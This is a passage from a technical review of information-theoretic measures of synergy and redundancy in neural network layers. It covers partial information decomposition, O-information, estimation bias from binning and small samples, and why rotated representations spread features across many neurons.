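| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Eight neurons give more than 5 × 10²² atoms, as Williams and Beer noted in 2010. For any number of neurons, the number of atoms is two less than a Dedekind number, a quantity from combinatorics. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) reports that mathematicians know the Dedekind numbers only up to the ninth.

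Five neurons thus give 31 equations for 7,579 unknowns. To find the atoms, a researcher needs a redundancy measure that works for groups as well as for single neurons, and has to apply it to every possible collection of groups, then subtract. With three neurons, for example, the atom {3}{12} is the redundancy between neuron 3 and the pair of neurons 1 and 2, minus the three simpler atoms which that redundancy contains ({1}{3}, {2}{3} and {1}{2}{3}). Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, found a formula that does this subtraction with much less computation, although the number of atoms stays the same. They used it to decompose the information in five frequency bands of the brain's electrical activity.

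The atoms also may not add up to the total, as happened with two independent bits and their exclusive-or. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that no decomposition built on these atoms can satisfy their axioms and make the parts add up for every system of three or more neurons. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, repair the sum for three variables with a different rule for adding atoms, but show that no rule of that type works for four or more. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) revisits the three-variable repair. A measure can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the axioms, as shared exclusions does.

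### Representational complexity

Ehrlich summarises the atoms by asking how many neurons an observer has to see at once to get an average piece of the layer's information. Each atom has a degree of synergy *m*, which is the size of the smallest group that provides it. The atom {3}{12} has m = 1, because neuron 3 is enough, and {12}{345} has m = 2. Representational complexity is the average of *m*, with each atom weighted by its share of the information:

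C = (1/I) · Σ Π(α) · m(α)

Here *I* is the information that the whole layer gives about the target, and Π(α) is the amount in atom α. If no atom is negative, C ranges from 1, when single neurons provide all of that information, to the number of neurons in the layer, when no group smaller than the whole layer provides any.

Ehrlich applies the shared-exclusions measure to several small codes. The simplest is a one-hot code, which has one neuron per label and turns on only the correct label's neuron. Its complexity, C, is 1 for any number of labels. The neuron that is on identifies the label by itself, and the other neurons together also identify it by being off. These two observations rule out exactly the same labels, so all of the information is in atoms that one neuron can provide. But which neuron suffices varies from input to input. With four labels, any fixed neuron gives only 0.81 of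 the 2 bits, so a researcher could not read the label from one chosen neuron even though C = 1.

The four labels can also be written as two binary digits, with one neuron per digit. (Ehrlich's version has two copies of each neuron, which doesn't change the result.) The complexity is now 1.21. For two neurons, the redundant and unique atoms have m = 1 and the synergy has m = 2, so the definition reduces to

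C = 1 + S/I

When the target is the pair of neurons itself, the measures disagree about the synergy, even though the code is the same. Shared exclusions gives 0.415 bits of synergy out of 2, and so a complexity of 1.21. Union synergy is 0, which would make the complexity 1. Minimum mutual information gives 1 bit of synergy and a complexity of 1.5.

The disagreement carries over to larger codes. When four independent binary neurons encode 16 equally likely labels, Ehrlich reports a complexity of 1.67. Under the shared-exclusions formula, 2.19 of the 4 bits are available from single neurons, 1.10 need two neurons, 0.54 need three and 0.17 need all four. Ehrlich takes this to suggest that a layer closer to full capacity must store more of its information synergistically, but that depends on the measure. If a measure treats independent neurons that encode separate binary digits of the label as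 sharing no information, each neuron contributes its own bit and the complexity is 1, even though the layer is full.

Ehrlich also computes the complexity of exclusive-or, where one would expect a value of 2. Each neuron in this example has eight activation levels, and the target is the exclusive-or of whether each activation is above a threshold. The complexity is 1.89 for two such neurons and 2.83 for the parity of three. The values fall short because shared exclusions assigns negative redundancy to exclusive-or, and the size of the shortfall depends on the number of levels. The redundancy is about −0.1 bits with eight levels. With on-off neurons it is −0.585 bits, which leaves a synergy of 0.415 bits and a complexity of only 1.42. A layer's complexity can therefore change with the number of activation levels, even if the rule that connects the neurons to the target stays the same. Any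 measure without negative atoms gives exactly 2 for both the eight-level and the on-off pair.

C also doesn't show extremes, because it is an average. In the 16-label code, C is below 2 even though an observer needs all four neurons to identify a label with certainty. Because C is a ratio, a layer that gives 0.01 bits of information about the target can have the same complexity as one that gives 3 bits.

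### Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability

Gutknecht and colleagues instead looked for averages over the atoms that are the same under every redundancy measure, so that nobody has to compute the atoms.

The degree of redundancy of an atom is the number of single neurons that provide it alone. It is 2 for {1}{2}, 1 for {3}{12}, and 0 for {12}. To find its average, add up the information that each neuron gives by itself:

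I(Z₁;T) + I(Z₂;T) + … + I(Zₙ;T)

An atom that three neurons each provide alone appears in three of these terms, and an atom that requires a pair appears in none. The sum therefore counts each atom as many times as its degree of redundancy. Dividing by the joint information gives the average:

r̄ = Σ I(Zⱼ;T) / I

The degree of vulnerability of an atom is the number of neurons that it can't do without. The atom {12}{13} has degree 1, because both of its groups contain neuron 1, while {12}{13}{23} has degree 0, because the information survives the loss of any one neuron. If neuron *j* is removed, the layer loses exactly the atoms that depend on it, and the loss equals the joint information minus what the remaining neurons give. Adding these losses over all neurons counts each atom once for every neuron it depends on, so

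v̄ = Σ [I − I(all neurons except j;T)] / I

Every quantity in the two formulas is an ordinary mutual information, which is a combination of entropies. A layer of 100 neurons requires 201 mutual informations: one for each neuron, one for each set of 99 neurons, and one for the whole layer.

For exclusive-or, each neuron gives 0 bits alone, so r̄ = 0. Removing either neuron loses the full bit, so v̄ = (1 + 1)/1 = 2. When the neurons are two independent bits and the target is both bits together, each neuron gives 1 of the 2 bits and removing either loses 1 bit, so r̄ = 1 and v̄ = 1. When two neurons carry the same bit and that bit is the target, each gives the full bit and removing either loses nothing, so r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0. The two degrees add up to 2 for any two neurons, so vulnerability gives new information only for layers of three or more.

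r̄ and v̄ also differ in a larger layer that computes exclusive-or with a spare copy of each neuron. No single neuron gives any information, so r̄ is still 0. But losing any one neuron now does no damage, so v̄ falls from 2 to 0. An observer still has to combine two neurons to learn anything, so low vulnerability doesn't show that single neurons are informative.

If no atom is negative, an r̄ below 1 means that at least a fraction 1 − r̄ of the information is unavailable from any single neuron, so at r̄ = 0.7 at least 30% is synergistic in this sense. An r̄ above 1 guarantees only that at least a fraction (r̄ − 1)/(n − 1) is redundant, which is 1% for 101 neurons and r̄ = 2. Synergy can still be present when r̄ is above 1. Suppose ten neurons copy one bit of the target, and two others are independent bits whose exclusive-or is a second bit. The neurons' separate contributions add up to 10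 bits and the joint information is 2 bits, so r̄ = 5, although half of the information requires a pair.

The same imbalance affects an older measure from neuroscience, the redundancy-synergy index, which is

RSI = Σ I(Zⱼ;T) − I = (r̄ − 1) · I

This is whole-minus-sum synergy with its sign changed. Gutknecht and colleagues show what it measures in terms of atoms. Information that *k* neurons each provide alone counts *k* − 1 times towards redundancy, but information that no single neuron provides counts only once towards synergy, however many neurons it requires. In the layer of twelve neurons, one bit of redundant information contributes +9 and one bit of synergistic information contributes −1, so the index is +8. Whole-minus-sum synergy can therefore be strongly negative in a wide layer when many neurons carry copies of a small amount of information.

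They also define a dual index, (1 − v̄) · I, which reverses the imbalance. Information that depends on *k* neurons counts *k* − 1 times towards synergy, and all information that remains after the loss of any one neuron counts once towards redundancy. For the layer of twelve neurons, the index is 0, because only the two exclusive-or neurons are indispensable, so v̄ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

### Information order by order

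Another way to avoid the atoms is to track how much an observer learns as the number of observed neurons grows. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, average the information about the target over all groups of *k* neurons, and subtract the average over all groups of *k* − 1:

Dₖ = average I(k neurons;T) − average I(k − 1 neurons;T)

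They treat Dₖ as the information of order *k*. It is never negative, because extra neurons can't reduce what is known on average, and the orders add up to the joint information. For exclusive-or, D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1 bit, as expected.

The difficulty is unique information. For two neurons, substituting the atoms gives

D₁ = R + ½(U₁ + U₂)

D₂ = S + ½(U₁ + U₂)

so half of the unique information ends up in the second order, alongside the synergy. When two independent bits are the target, D₁ and D₂ are both 1 bit, although each neuron simply reports its own bit. Reing and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes unique information with other quantities, and regard this as an unavoidable result of using fewer terms.

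The effect grows with the size of the layer. If one neuron in a layer of 100 copies the target and the rest are noise, a random group of *k* neurons contains the useful one with probability *k*/100. Each order then receives a hundredth of the information, so the average order is 50.5, but the representational complexity is 1 because one neuron suffices. The average order describes a randomly chosen group, while the representational complexity describes the best group. The best group usually matters more for interpretability, since a researcher can search for the useful neuron.

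Computing the information at each order requires only entropies, but it requires many of them. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10²⁹ groups of 50, so the averages have to be estimated from a sample of groups. Reing and colleagues warn that such a sample can severely underestimate the information at a given order.

### O-information

Sometimes the question is about the neurons themselves, without a target. Older work extended the balance of synergy and redundancy to larger systems with interaction information, an alternating sum of the entropies of all subsets of the variables. Williams and Beer show that this measure cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy with three neurons and a target. It is 1 bit both when the target is the parity of the neurons, which is pure synergy, and when all three neurons copy the target, which is pure redundancy.

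Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed O-information as a replacement. It compares two measures of how strongly *n* variables depend on one another:

total correlation = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

dual total correlation = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

Ω = total correlation − dual total correlation

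The total correlation is the entropy the variables would have if they were independent, minus the entropy they actually have. The dual total correlation is the part of the actual entropy that more than one variable shares. *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms* (Rebbin, Down and colleagues, 2025) explains that total correlation leans towards redundancy and dual total correlation towards synergy, so the difference between the two measures shows which dominates.

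If three variables are copies of one fair bit, their separate entropies add up to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 1, so the total correlation is 2. Any two of the variables determine the third, so the dual total correlation is 1 − 0 = 1, and Ω = 2 − 1 = +1. If two variables are independent fair bits and the third is their exclusive-or, the joint entropy is 2 bits. The total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1, the dual total correlation is 2 − 0 = 2, and Ω = 1 − 2 = −1. Rosas and colleagues prove that for *n* binary variables, Ω ranges from 2 − *n*, which only parity reaches, to *n* − 2, which only copies reach. With three variables, Ω is exactly redundancy minus synergy.

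Like the two degrees, O-information has a simple formula, which needs the joint entropy, the entropy of each variable, and the entropy of each set that leaves one variable out. But it gives only the net balance of redundancy and synergy. The contributions of independent parts are added together, so three copies of one bit next to an unrelated exclusive-or triple have Ω = 0. A set of unrelated pairs also has Ω = 0, though it has no higher-order structure. The sum of the two correlations measures the overall strength of the dependence, which helps to distinguish a balanced system from one with no dependence. Rebbin and colleagues recommend treating strength and balance as separate axes.

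The more serious problem for questions about interpretability is that O-information treats the target, if a researcher includes it, like any other variable. In the exclusive-or layer with a spare copy of each neuron, the four neurons and the target have a joint entropy of 2 bits. The total correlation is 5 − 2 = 3 bits and the dual total correlation is 2 bits, so Ω = +1 bit. The positive value means that redundancy from the copies outweighs synergy from the exclusive-or, even though no neuron alone gives any information about the target.

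### The summaries side by side

The table gives the measures defined above for seven small layers. The neurons are binary except in the layer with a shared letter, where each neuron has four states because it carries both the letter and a binary digit of its own. The complexity column uses shared exclusions. The average order is the mean of *k* weighted by Dₖ, and Ehrlich uses it for comparison with representational complexity. O-information includes the target as a variable.

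| Layer and target | Complexity | Average order | Redundancy r̄ | Vulnerability v̄ | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two neurons | 1.42 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Target is the pair itself | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared letter plus exclusive-or | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicated bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One-hot code, four labels | 1 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 16 labels, four neurons | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
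| Exclusive-or with spare copies | 1.42 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows are identical in every column, but in one layer each neuron encodes a separate bit, while in the other both neurons encode the same letter and the second bit of the target is available only from the pair. Most people would say that the first layer has no synergy and that half of the second layer's information is synergistic. Union synergy matches this judgement and would give complexities of 1 and 1.5. But it doesn't extend consistently to three or more neurons, so it offers no general way to make this distinction for a whole layer.

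### Sampling neurons or grouping them

Representational complexity still requires every atom, so layers with more than about five neurons need another method. One option is to decompose only the information carried by five randomly chosen neurons. Ehrlich argues that this gives no bound on the complexity of the full layer, because the result can be too high or too low.

Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 are independent bits, and that neuron 3 and the target both equal their exclusive-or. Neuron 3 alone gives the target, so the layer's complexity is 1. A researcher who samples only neurons 1 and 2 finds pure synergy and, using a measure with no negative atoms, calculates a complexity of 2. This estimate is too high because the sample leaves out neuron 3.

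If neuron 3 carries an independent bit, and the target consists of that bit and the exclusive-or of neurons 1 and 2, then half of the layer's information about the target can be obtained only from neurons 1 and 2 together. A sample of neurons 1 and 3 gives only the independent bit, which comes from neuron 3 alone, so the complexity of the sample is 1. More generally, a sample of five neurons can never show information that takes six neurons to obtain.

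Grouping avoids this problem because it keeps all of the neurons. The researcher divides the layer into equal groups of *d* neurons and treats each group's joint activation as a single variable. A layer of ten neurons in pairs becomes five variables, few enough for a full decomposition. If C_group is the complexity calculated from the groups, then

C_group ≤ C ≤ d · C_group

Suppose an atom takes *m* neurons to obtain. Those neurons belong to at most *m* groups, so at most *m* groups are needed. Any set of groups that is enough contains *d* neurons per group, and those neurons are enough too, so *m* is at most *d* times the number of groups needed. The inequality therefore holds for every atom, and it also holds for the layer's average, in which each atom is weighted by its amount of information.

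Both limits can be reached. If the two neurons of an exclusive-or are in the same pair, that pair determines the target by itself and C_group is 1, while C is 2 for a measure without negative atoms. This is the upper limit with d = 2. If the neurons are in different pairs, C_group equals C, which is 2.

The averaging step requires nonnegative weights, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Ehrlich's measure can produce negative atoms, so the proof doesn't cover every case to which the paper applies the bound. The bound also becomes looser as layers get wider. A layer of 100 neurons in five groups has d = 20, so a grouped complexity of 1.2 would place the true value between 1.2 and 24. Ehrlich acknowledges that the bound is impractical for large networks, and suggests instead calculating the total information at each degree of synergy directly, using a decomposition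 that starts from synergy rather than redundancy.

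## How synergy is estimated in a trained network, and what goes wrong

Every measure in the previous sections starts from a table of probabilities listing how often each pattern of activations occurs with each value of the target. The table has four rows for exclusive-or, but for a trained network a researcher has to build it by running inputs through the network and counting. The resulting synergy estimate depends heavily on how finely the researcher measures the activations and on how many inputs they use.

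### The information in exact activations

Suppose a network receives one of 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the input has 12 bits of entropy, and each layer computes its activations deterministically. If the neurons use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that the weights for which this fails form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random have zero probability of landing in it. The exact activations therefore identify the input. Whether or not the network has been trained, the layer carries all 12 bits about the input, and all of the label's entropy if the input determines the label. With continuous inputs, the information about the input is infinite, because an exact real number has unlimited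 decimal places.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) show in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that, for a deterministic network, a training objective built from mutual information is either infinite for almost all weights or constant over whole regions of them. The training algorithm therefore can't use small changes to the weights to find which direction improves the objective.

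The argument also applies to a single neuron, which almost always has a different exact activation for each of the 4,096 inputs. Each neuron alone then gives all of the information about the label, so a second neuron can add none. The upper limit on synergy, I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂), is therefore zero, and any measure without negative atoms would show complete redundancy in every such network, including one with random weights.

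This information is useless in practice, since some of it sits in the tenth decimal place. Researchers therefore sort the activations into bins, but then the bins help to determine the answer. Here are two neurons and four equally likely inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

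With two bins split at 0.5, the label is the exclusive-or of the two neurons' binned activations, and their 1 bit of information about it is purely synergistic. With the same activations in bins of width 0.1, either neuron alone identifies the input, so that bit is purely redundant.

### The information-plane dispute

Binning caused a long argument about deep learning. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer had about the input and about the label during training, and plotted the two against each other in what they called the information plane. They used a network of tanh neurons and sorted each neuron's activations into 30 equal bins. They reported that the network first fits the data quickly, then enters a slow "compression" phase in which its layers lose information about the input. They proposed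 that compression explains why deep networks work well on new data.

But the true information in such a network cannot change during training. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the curves with smaller and smaller bins and found that they converge to a constant 12 bits.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the compression to the shape of the tanh function, using the example of one neuron with one input. While the neuron's weight is small, its activations stay near zero, and they spread over more bins as the weight grows. Once the weight is large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, which leaves about 1 bit of information about the input. ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have no upper limit at which activations can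 collect. When they retrained the network with ReLU neurons, the information about the input only rose.

Saxe and colleagues also found no compression in networks of purely linear neurons, where they could calculate the information exactly once they had assumed a level of noise. This result answers one reply to their critique, recounted by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. Lorenzen and colleagues found that different ways of binning give qualitatively different results, some supporting the original claims and others contradicting them.

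Goldfeld and colleagues give the most useful interpretation of the binned curves, that they measure clustering. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class move closer together, so more of them share a bin. The network really does change, but it doesn't lose information. Measuring synergy by binning an ordinary tanh network has the same problem, because the results can shift when the neurons merely saturate.

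### Giving the network a finite resolution

The information is finite and meaningful only if the network itself has limited precision. Ehrlich rounds every activation to one of four or eight levels, during training as well as analysis. Later layers then receive only the rounded values, so a neuron cannot pass on anything that the analysis ignores. Five neurons with eight levels each can carry at most 15 bits. Gutknecht and colleagues also use eight levels, but round each activation at random to one of the two nearest levels.

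The results describe networks with coarsely quantised activations rather than ordinary networks. Ehrlich's small digit classifier still learns with eight activation levels, classifying about 95% of new images correctly. The method suits activation functions with a fixed range, such as tanh, so Ehrlich did not quantise the ReLU layers of a larger network, whose activations have no upper limit.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to each hidden neuron while the network trains and runs. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network without noise and one with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 each misclassified about 50 validation images. The number rose to 86 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

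The noise must be part of the network for the same reason that the rounding must. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different mutual information when a researcher adds noise only for the analysis. For example, doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged but makes fixed noise half as large relative to the activations.

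Noise also creates some synergy, because union synergy and minimum mutual information count the information gained from a second noisy copy of the same signal as synergy. The amount of synergy in a noisy network therefore depends partly on the noise level.

A simpler approach is to treat the activations and the target as jointly Gaussian, which makes the mutual information a function of their covariances:

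I(Z;T) = ½ · log₂( |Σ_Z| · |Σ_T| / |Σ_ZT| )

Here Σ_Z, Σ_T and Σ_ZT are the covariance matrices of the neurons, the target and both together, and the bars denote determinants. For 100 neurons, Σ_Z has 5,050 distinct entries to estimate, while 100 eight-level neurons have about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. However, the Gaussian formula detects only linear relationships. In exclusive-or, where the information about the target is purely synergistic, every pair of variables has zero covariance, so the formula gives 0 bits instead of 1.

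### Too many patterns, too few images

Quantisation makes the information well defined, but a researcher still has to estimate it from a limited number of inputs. The usual method is to count how often each pattern occurs and treat the frequencies as probabilities. This makes entropy come out too low on average, because a small sample misses many of the rare patterns. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) reviews the problem and the many corrections for it, which began with Miller's. For a variable with *K* possible states and *N* samples, the first-order shortfall is

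(K − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits

The effect on mutual information follows from I(Z;T) = H(Z) + H(T) − H(Z,T). The joint entropy has the most states, so it falls short by the most, and it enters with a minus sign. With *K* activation patterns and *C* classes, the estimate of the mutual information is therefore too high by about

(K − 1)(C − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits

The next table applies this to 60,000 images in ten equally common classes, with neurons that each have eight levels. The last column gives the average estimate from counting when the neurons are pure noise and every pattern is equally likely, so the correct answer is always 0.

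| Neurons | Possible patterns | First-order bias (bits) | Counted information in pure noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The formula fails for five neurons, where it gives an error of 3.5 bits even though the label's entropy is only 3.32 bits. It assumes that each combination of pattern and class occurs many times, but there are 327,680 possible combinations and only 60,000 images. The actual error is still large, because about 16% of the images have a pattern that no other image shares, and counting treats each of those patterns as a perfect predictor of its label.

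The bias grows so quickly with group size that it looks exactly like synergy. The five noise neurons appear to give almost no information individually but 2.2 bits together. Their estimated degree of redundancy is close to 0, and their estimated degree of vulnerability is about 3.8 out of a possible 5. Reducing the bias for five neurons to 0.01 bits would take about 21 million images.

In real layers the bias is usually smaller than this because they don't use every pattern. If only 500 patterns occur, the formula gives a bias of about 0.05 bits. But if training clusters the activations, fewer patterns occur and the bias shrinks, so a naive estimate can show synergy falling over training even when the true synergy stays the same.

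Gutknecht and colleagues treat the training set as the entire population, with each image equally likely, so they can calculate the information instead of estimating it. Ehrlich also uses the training set by default, reasoning that these images shape the network. This changes the question from how a network encodes handwritten digits in general to how it encodes these particular ones. In the example with five noise neurons, the 2.2 bits would now be correct, because someone with a list of every training image's pattern could use it to guess the labels. The list would not help with a new image.

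### O-information has a bias of its own

O-information, the balance of redundancy and synergy among a set of variables, is a combination of entropies, so counting distorts it too. For three variables,

Ω = H(X₁,X₂,X₃) + Σ H(Xⱼ) − Σ H(pairs)

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, simulated three independent variables, for which Ω should be 0. With 50 bins per variable and 10,000 samples, the average estimate was about −3.11. The lowest possible value with 50 bins is −5.64, so the independent variables appeared more than half as synergistic as three variables with 50 bins can be. The sample cannot contain most of the 125,000 possible bin combinations, so the estimated three-way entropy is far too low, which lowers the estimate of Ω.

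Small samples can also make a system look less synergistic than it is. This happened when Gehlen and colleagues made the third variable a function of the other two, so that the system was as synergistic as possible. The estimate was too low because the three variables then have no more joint patterns than two of them do, and the formula subtracts three pair entropies that are all too low.

A correction derived from the entropy formula helps only partly. With 1,684 samples and ten bins, independent variables had an average Ω of −0.377 before the correction and −0.142 after it. The researchers who derived it conclude that simulations of independent variables are still needed as a benchmark. When they applied the correction to a Finnish health study of that size, 14 of the 50 groups of variables that had looked most synergistic dropped out of the top 50, although the top five stayed the same.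 Large samples are necessary even in very small systems. In *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026), clear patterns among three variables required about 10,000 samples.

### Synergy in a layer that has learned nothing

Even an exact calculation of synergy can give a misleading picture of learning. A layer of ten eight-level neurons with random weights has about a billion possible patterns, so if the weights spread the images out reasonably well, nearly every one of the 60,000 training images gets its own pattern. The ten neurons together identify the image and hence its label, which gives the full 3.32 bits of label information. If each neuron alone gives only 0.1 bits, the individual values sum to 1 bit and the degree of redundancy is 1/3.32 = 0.30. At least 70% of the label information is then synergistic, although the network has learned nothing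 about digits.

If training then makes single neurons more informative about the label, the total stays at 3.32 bits and the measured synergy falls. Ehrlich finds high representational complexity early in training and suggests that interactions among many neurons play a major role then. But random weights can produce the same result without any learned interactions. The degree of vulnerability can be uninformative in wide layers for a related reason. If any 99 of 100 neurons are enough to identify every training image, removing one neuron loses no information, and the degree is 0 whatever the layer has learned.

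Comparing the result with a null model, a version of the analysis with the structure of interest removed, helps to separate these effects from learning. The null model that takes the least compute keeps the activations and shuffles the labels among the images. Any label information that remains comes from chance matches between patterns and labels. In the example above, the ten neurons together still give 3.32 bits after shuffling, because each image still has its own pattern, while the information from each single neuron falls from 0.1 bits to about 0.0008. Only the single-neuron figures are therefore evidence of learning. Net synergy is also lower with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, at 2.3 bits instead of 3.3.

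A researcher can run the same images through the same network with random weights to see what the architecture and the images produce without training, which shuffling labels does not show. Riedl and Rosas use this comparison to argue that the synergy in the middle layers of language models is learned, because randomly initialised models lack it.

As a more demanding test, Ehrlich trained a new network on the digit images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Representational complexity peaked around the 200th pass through the data, as the network began to fit the labels. It then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. So low complexity on the training set doesn't show that a network has found features that generalise, because memorisation can produce it too.

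Gutknecht and colleagues leave null models and bias corrections for their two degrees to future work. The lack of these matters most for wide layers. Their method needs few mutual informations, but for a layer of 100 neurons, 101 of these mutual informations involve at least 99 neurons, and each of those has the full sampling problem.

### Estimators for larger and continuous systems

Nobody can count the patterns of 100 neurons, so estimators for larger systems have to make assumptions. A common one for continuous data is the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which infers mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) derives a formula for its bias and tests whether subtracting the predicted bias helps. The prediction is accurate when the researcher knows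 the right parameter, but that parameter is difficult to estimate from the data. Across the tested settings, an estimator that used the known Gaussian model had lower error than the corrected KSG estimator. Neither estimator helps with a noiseless network, where the mutual information is infinite or constant.

Assuming a model of how neurons respond has a similar advantage. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026), the bias depends on the number of fitted parameters, which can be far smaller than the number of possible patterns. But if the model is wrong, more data won't correct the resulting error. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) makes this point about another shortcut, approximating entropy from how often several samples are identical. Larger samples make the approximation more precise but don't remove the gap between it and the true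 entropy.

*Modeling Higher-Order Brain Interactions via a Multi-View Information Bottleneck Framework* (2026) describes a similar choice for estimating O-information. The Gaussian formula is fast but uses only covariances, while a randomised estimator based on Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy, makes fewer assumptions about the data.

Neural networks can also estimate synergy. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, adapt an estimator called BATCH, which approximates union synergy for two high-dimensional continuous sources. It trains networks to represent probability distributions and adjusts them until each source's relationship with the target matches the data. They train these networks on three quarters of each dataset and calculate the atoms on the rest, which guards against the memorised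 patterns that inflate naive counts. The target must have a finite set of values, so they use multiple-choice questions. BATCH also handles only two sources, here an image and a text. A researcher could use it to compare two halves of a layer, but it would not show how information is divided among the neurons in each half.

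## Why a trained representation can end up synergistic

Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The loss usually has no term for how a layer divides information among its neurons, so divisions that lead to the same outputs have the same loss. The simplest argument for widespread synergy is that nearly all divisions with equal loss are synergistic.

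### The rotation argument

Write a layer's activations as a list *h*, and suppose the next layer begins by multiplying *h* by a weight matrix *W*. Pick any rotation *R* of activation space. Replace *h* with *Rh*, and replace *W* with *WRᵀ*, where *Rᵀ* is the rotation that undoes *R*. Then

(W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h

The next layer computes the same output as before for every input, so the loss doesn't change. The sum of the squared weights in *W* doesn't change either, so weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, doesn't favour one rotation over another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes such a layer as having no privileged basis, meaning nothing about the architecture makes the neuron axes special.

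*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) tests the equation in a small network. Rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the next layer's weights left the network's function unchanged to machine precision. Rotating it without adjusting those weights changed the outputs by as much as 25.5.

Very few rotations align a feature with a neuron axis. With two neurons, a feature lies along an axis at only four angles of rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that with *d* neurons, a typical rotation gives each neuron about 1/√d of the feature's magnitude. If training is equally likely to end at any rotation, almost every trained layer spreads each feature over many neurons.

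### A worked example

Take two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each following a bell curve with variance 1. Two neurons carry them, and each neuron has its own noise with variance 0.01. When the layer is rotated by an angle θ, the activations are

Z₁ = cos θ · f₁ − sin θ · f₂ + noise

Z₂ = sin θ · f₁ + cos θ · f₂ + noise

The target is f₁. Equal, independent Gaussian noise looks the same from every angle, so the two neurons together always give ½·log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.33 bits. The variance of each neuron is 1.01, and the squared correlation between neuron 1 and the target is cos²θ/1.01. Neuron 1 alone therefore gives

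I₁ = ½ · log₂ [ 1 / (1 − cos²θ/1.01) ]

and neuron 2 gives the same expression with sin²θ.

At 0 degrees, neuron 1 holds all 3.33 bits. At 15 degrees, it holds 1.86 bits and neuron 2 holds 0.05, which leaves a whole-minus-sum synergy of 1.42 bits. At 45 degrees, each neuron holds 0.49 bits and the synergy is 2.34 bits. Adding the two neurons recovers the missing information, because f₂ pushes them in opposite directions and cancels in the sum. But someone who looks at only one neuron can't tell whether f₁ or f₂ moved it.

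As with exclusive-or, the two neurons are statistically independent at every rotation, so searching for independent units can't distinguish the aligned layer from the rotated ones.

Suppose the layer has 768 neurons and 768 such features, each spread evenly over all the neurons. Each neuron then gives about 0.001 bits of information on f₁, and the 768 contributions add up to only 0.71 bits out of 3.33. As the noise shrinks to zero, the layer's information about f₁ grows without limit, while the sum over single neurons levels off at about 0.72 bits.

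Union synergy is even higher. Ver Steeg and colleagues proved that for any number of jointly Gaussian neurons and a one-dimensional target, the union information equals the information from the best single neuron. The union synergy is therefore 2.84 bits at 45 degrees and nearly all of the 3.33 bits with 768 neurons.

### What the example assumes about features

The example assumes that the features are equally strong and vary continuously, and both assumptions matter. If f₂ has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, it hardly interferes at 45 degrees, so both neurons are good copies of f₁. Each gives 2.55 bits about f₁, and the layer is strongly redundant.

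Or suppose that each of the 768 features is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in French, and that each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. The entropy of one such feature is only 0.29 bits, and the whole layer carries nearly all of it. Each of the 768 neurons carries about 0.0008 bits about the feature. These contributions add up to 0.60 bits, about twice the feature's entropy, so whole-minus-sum synergy is now negative.

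| Layer | Best single neuron | Sum over neurons | All neurons together | Whole-minus-sum | Together minus best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, 0° | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Two neurons, 5° | 2.92 | 2.93 | 3.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
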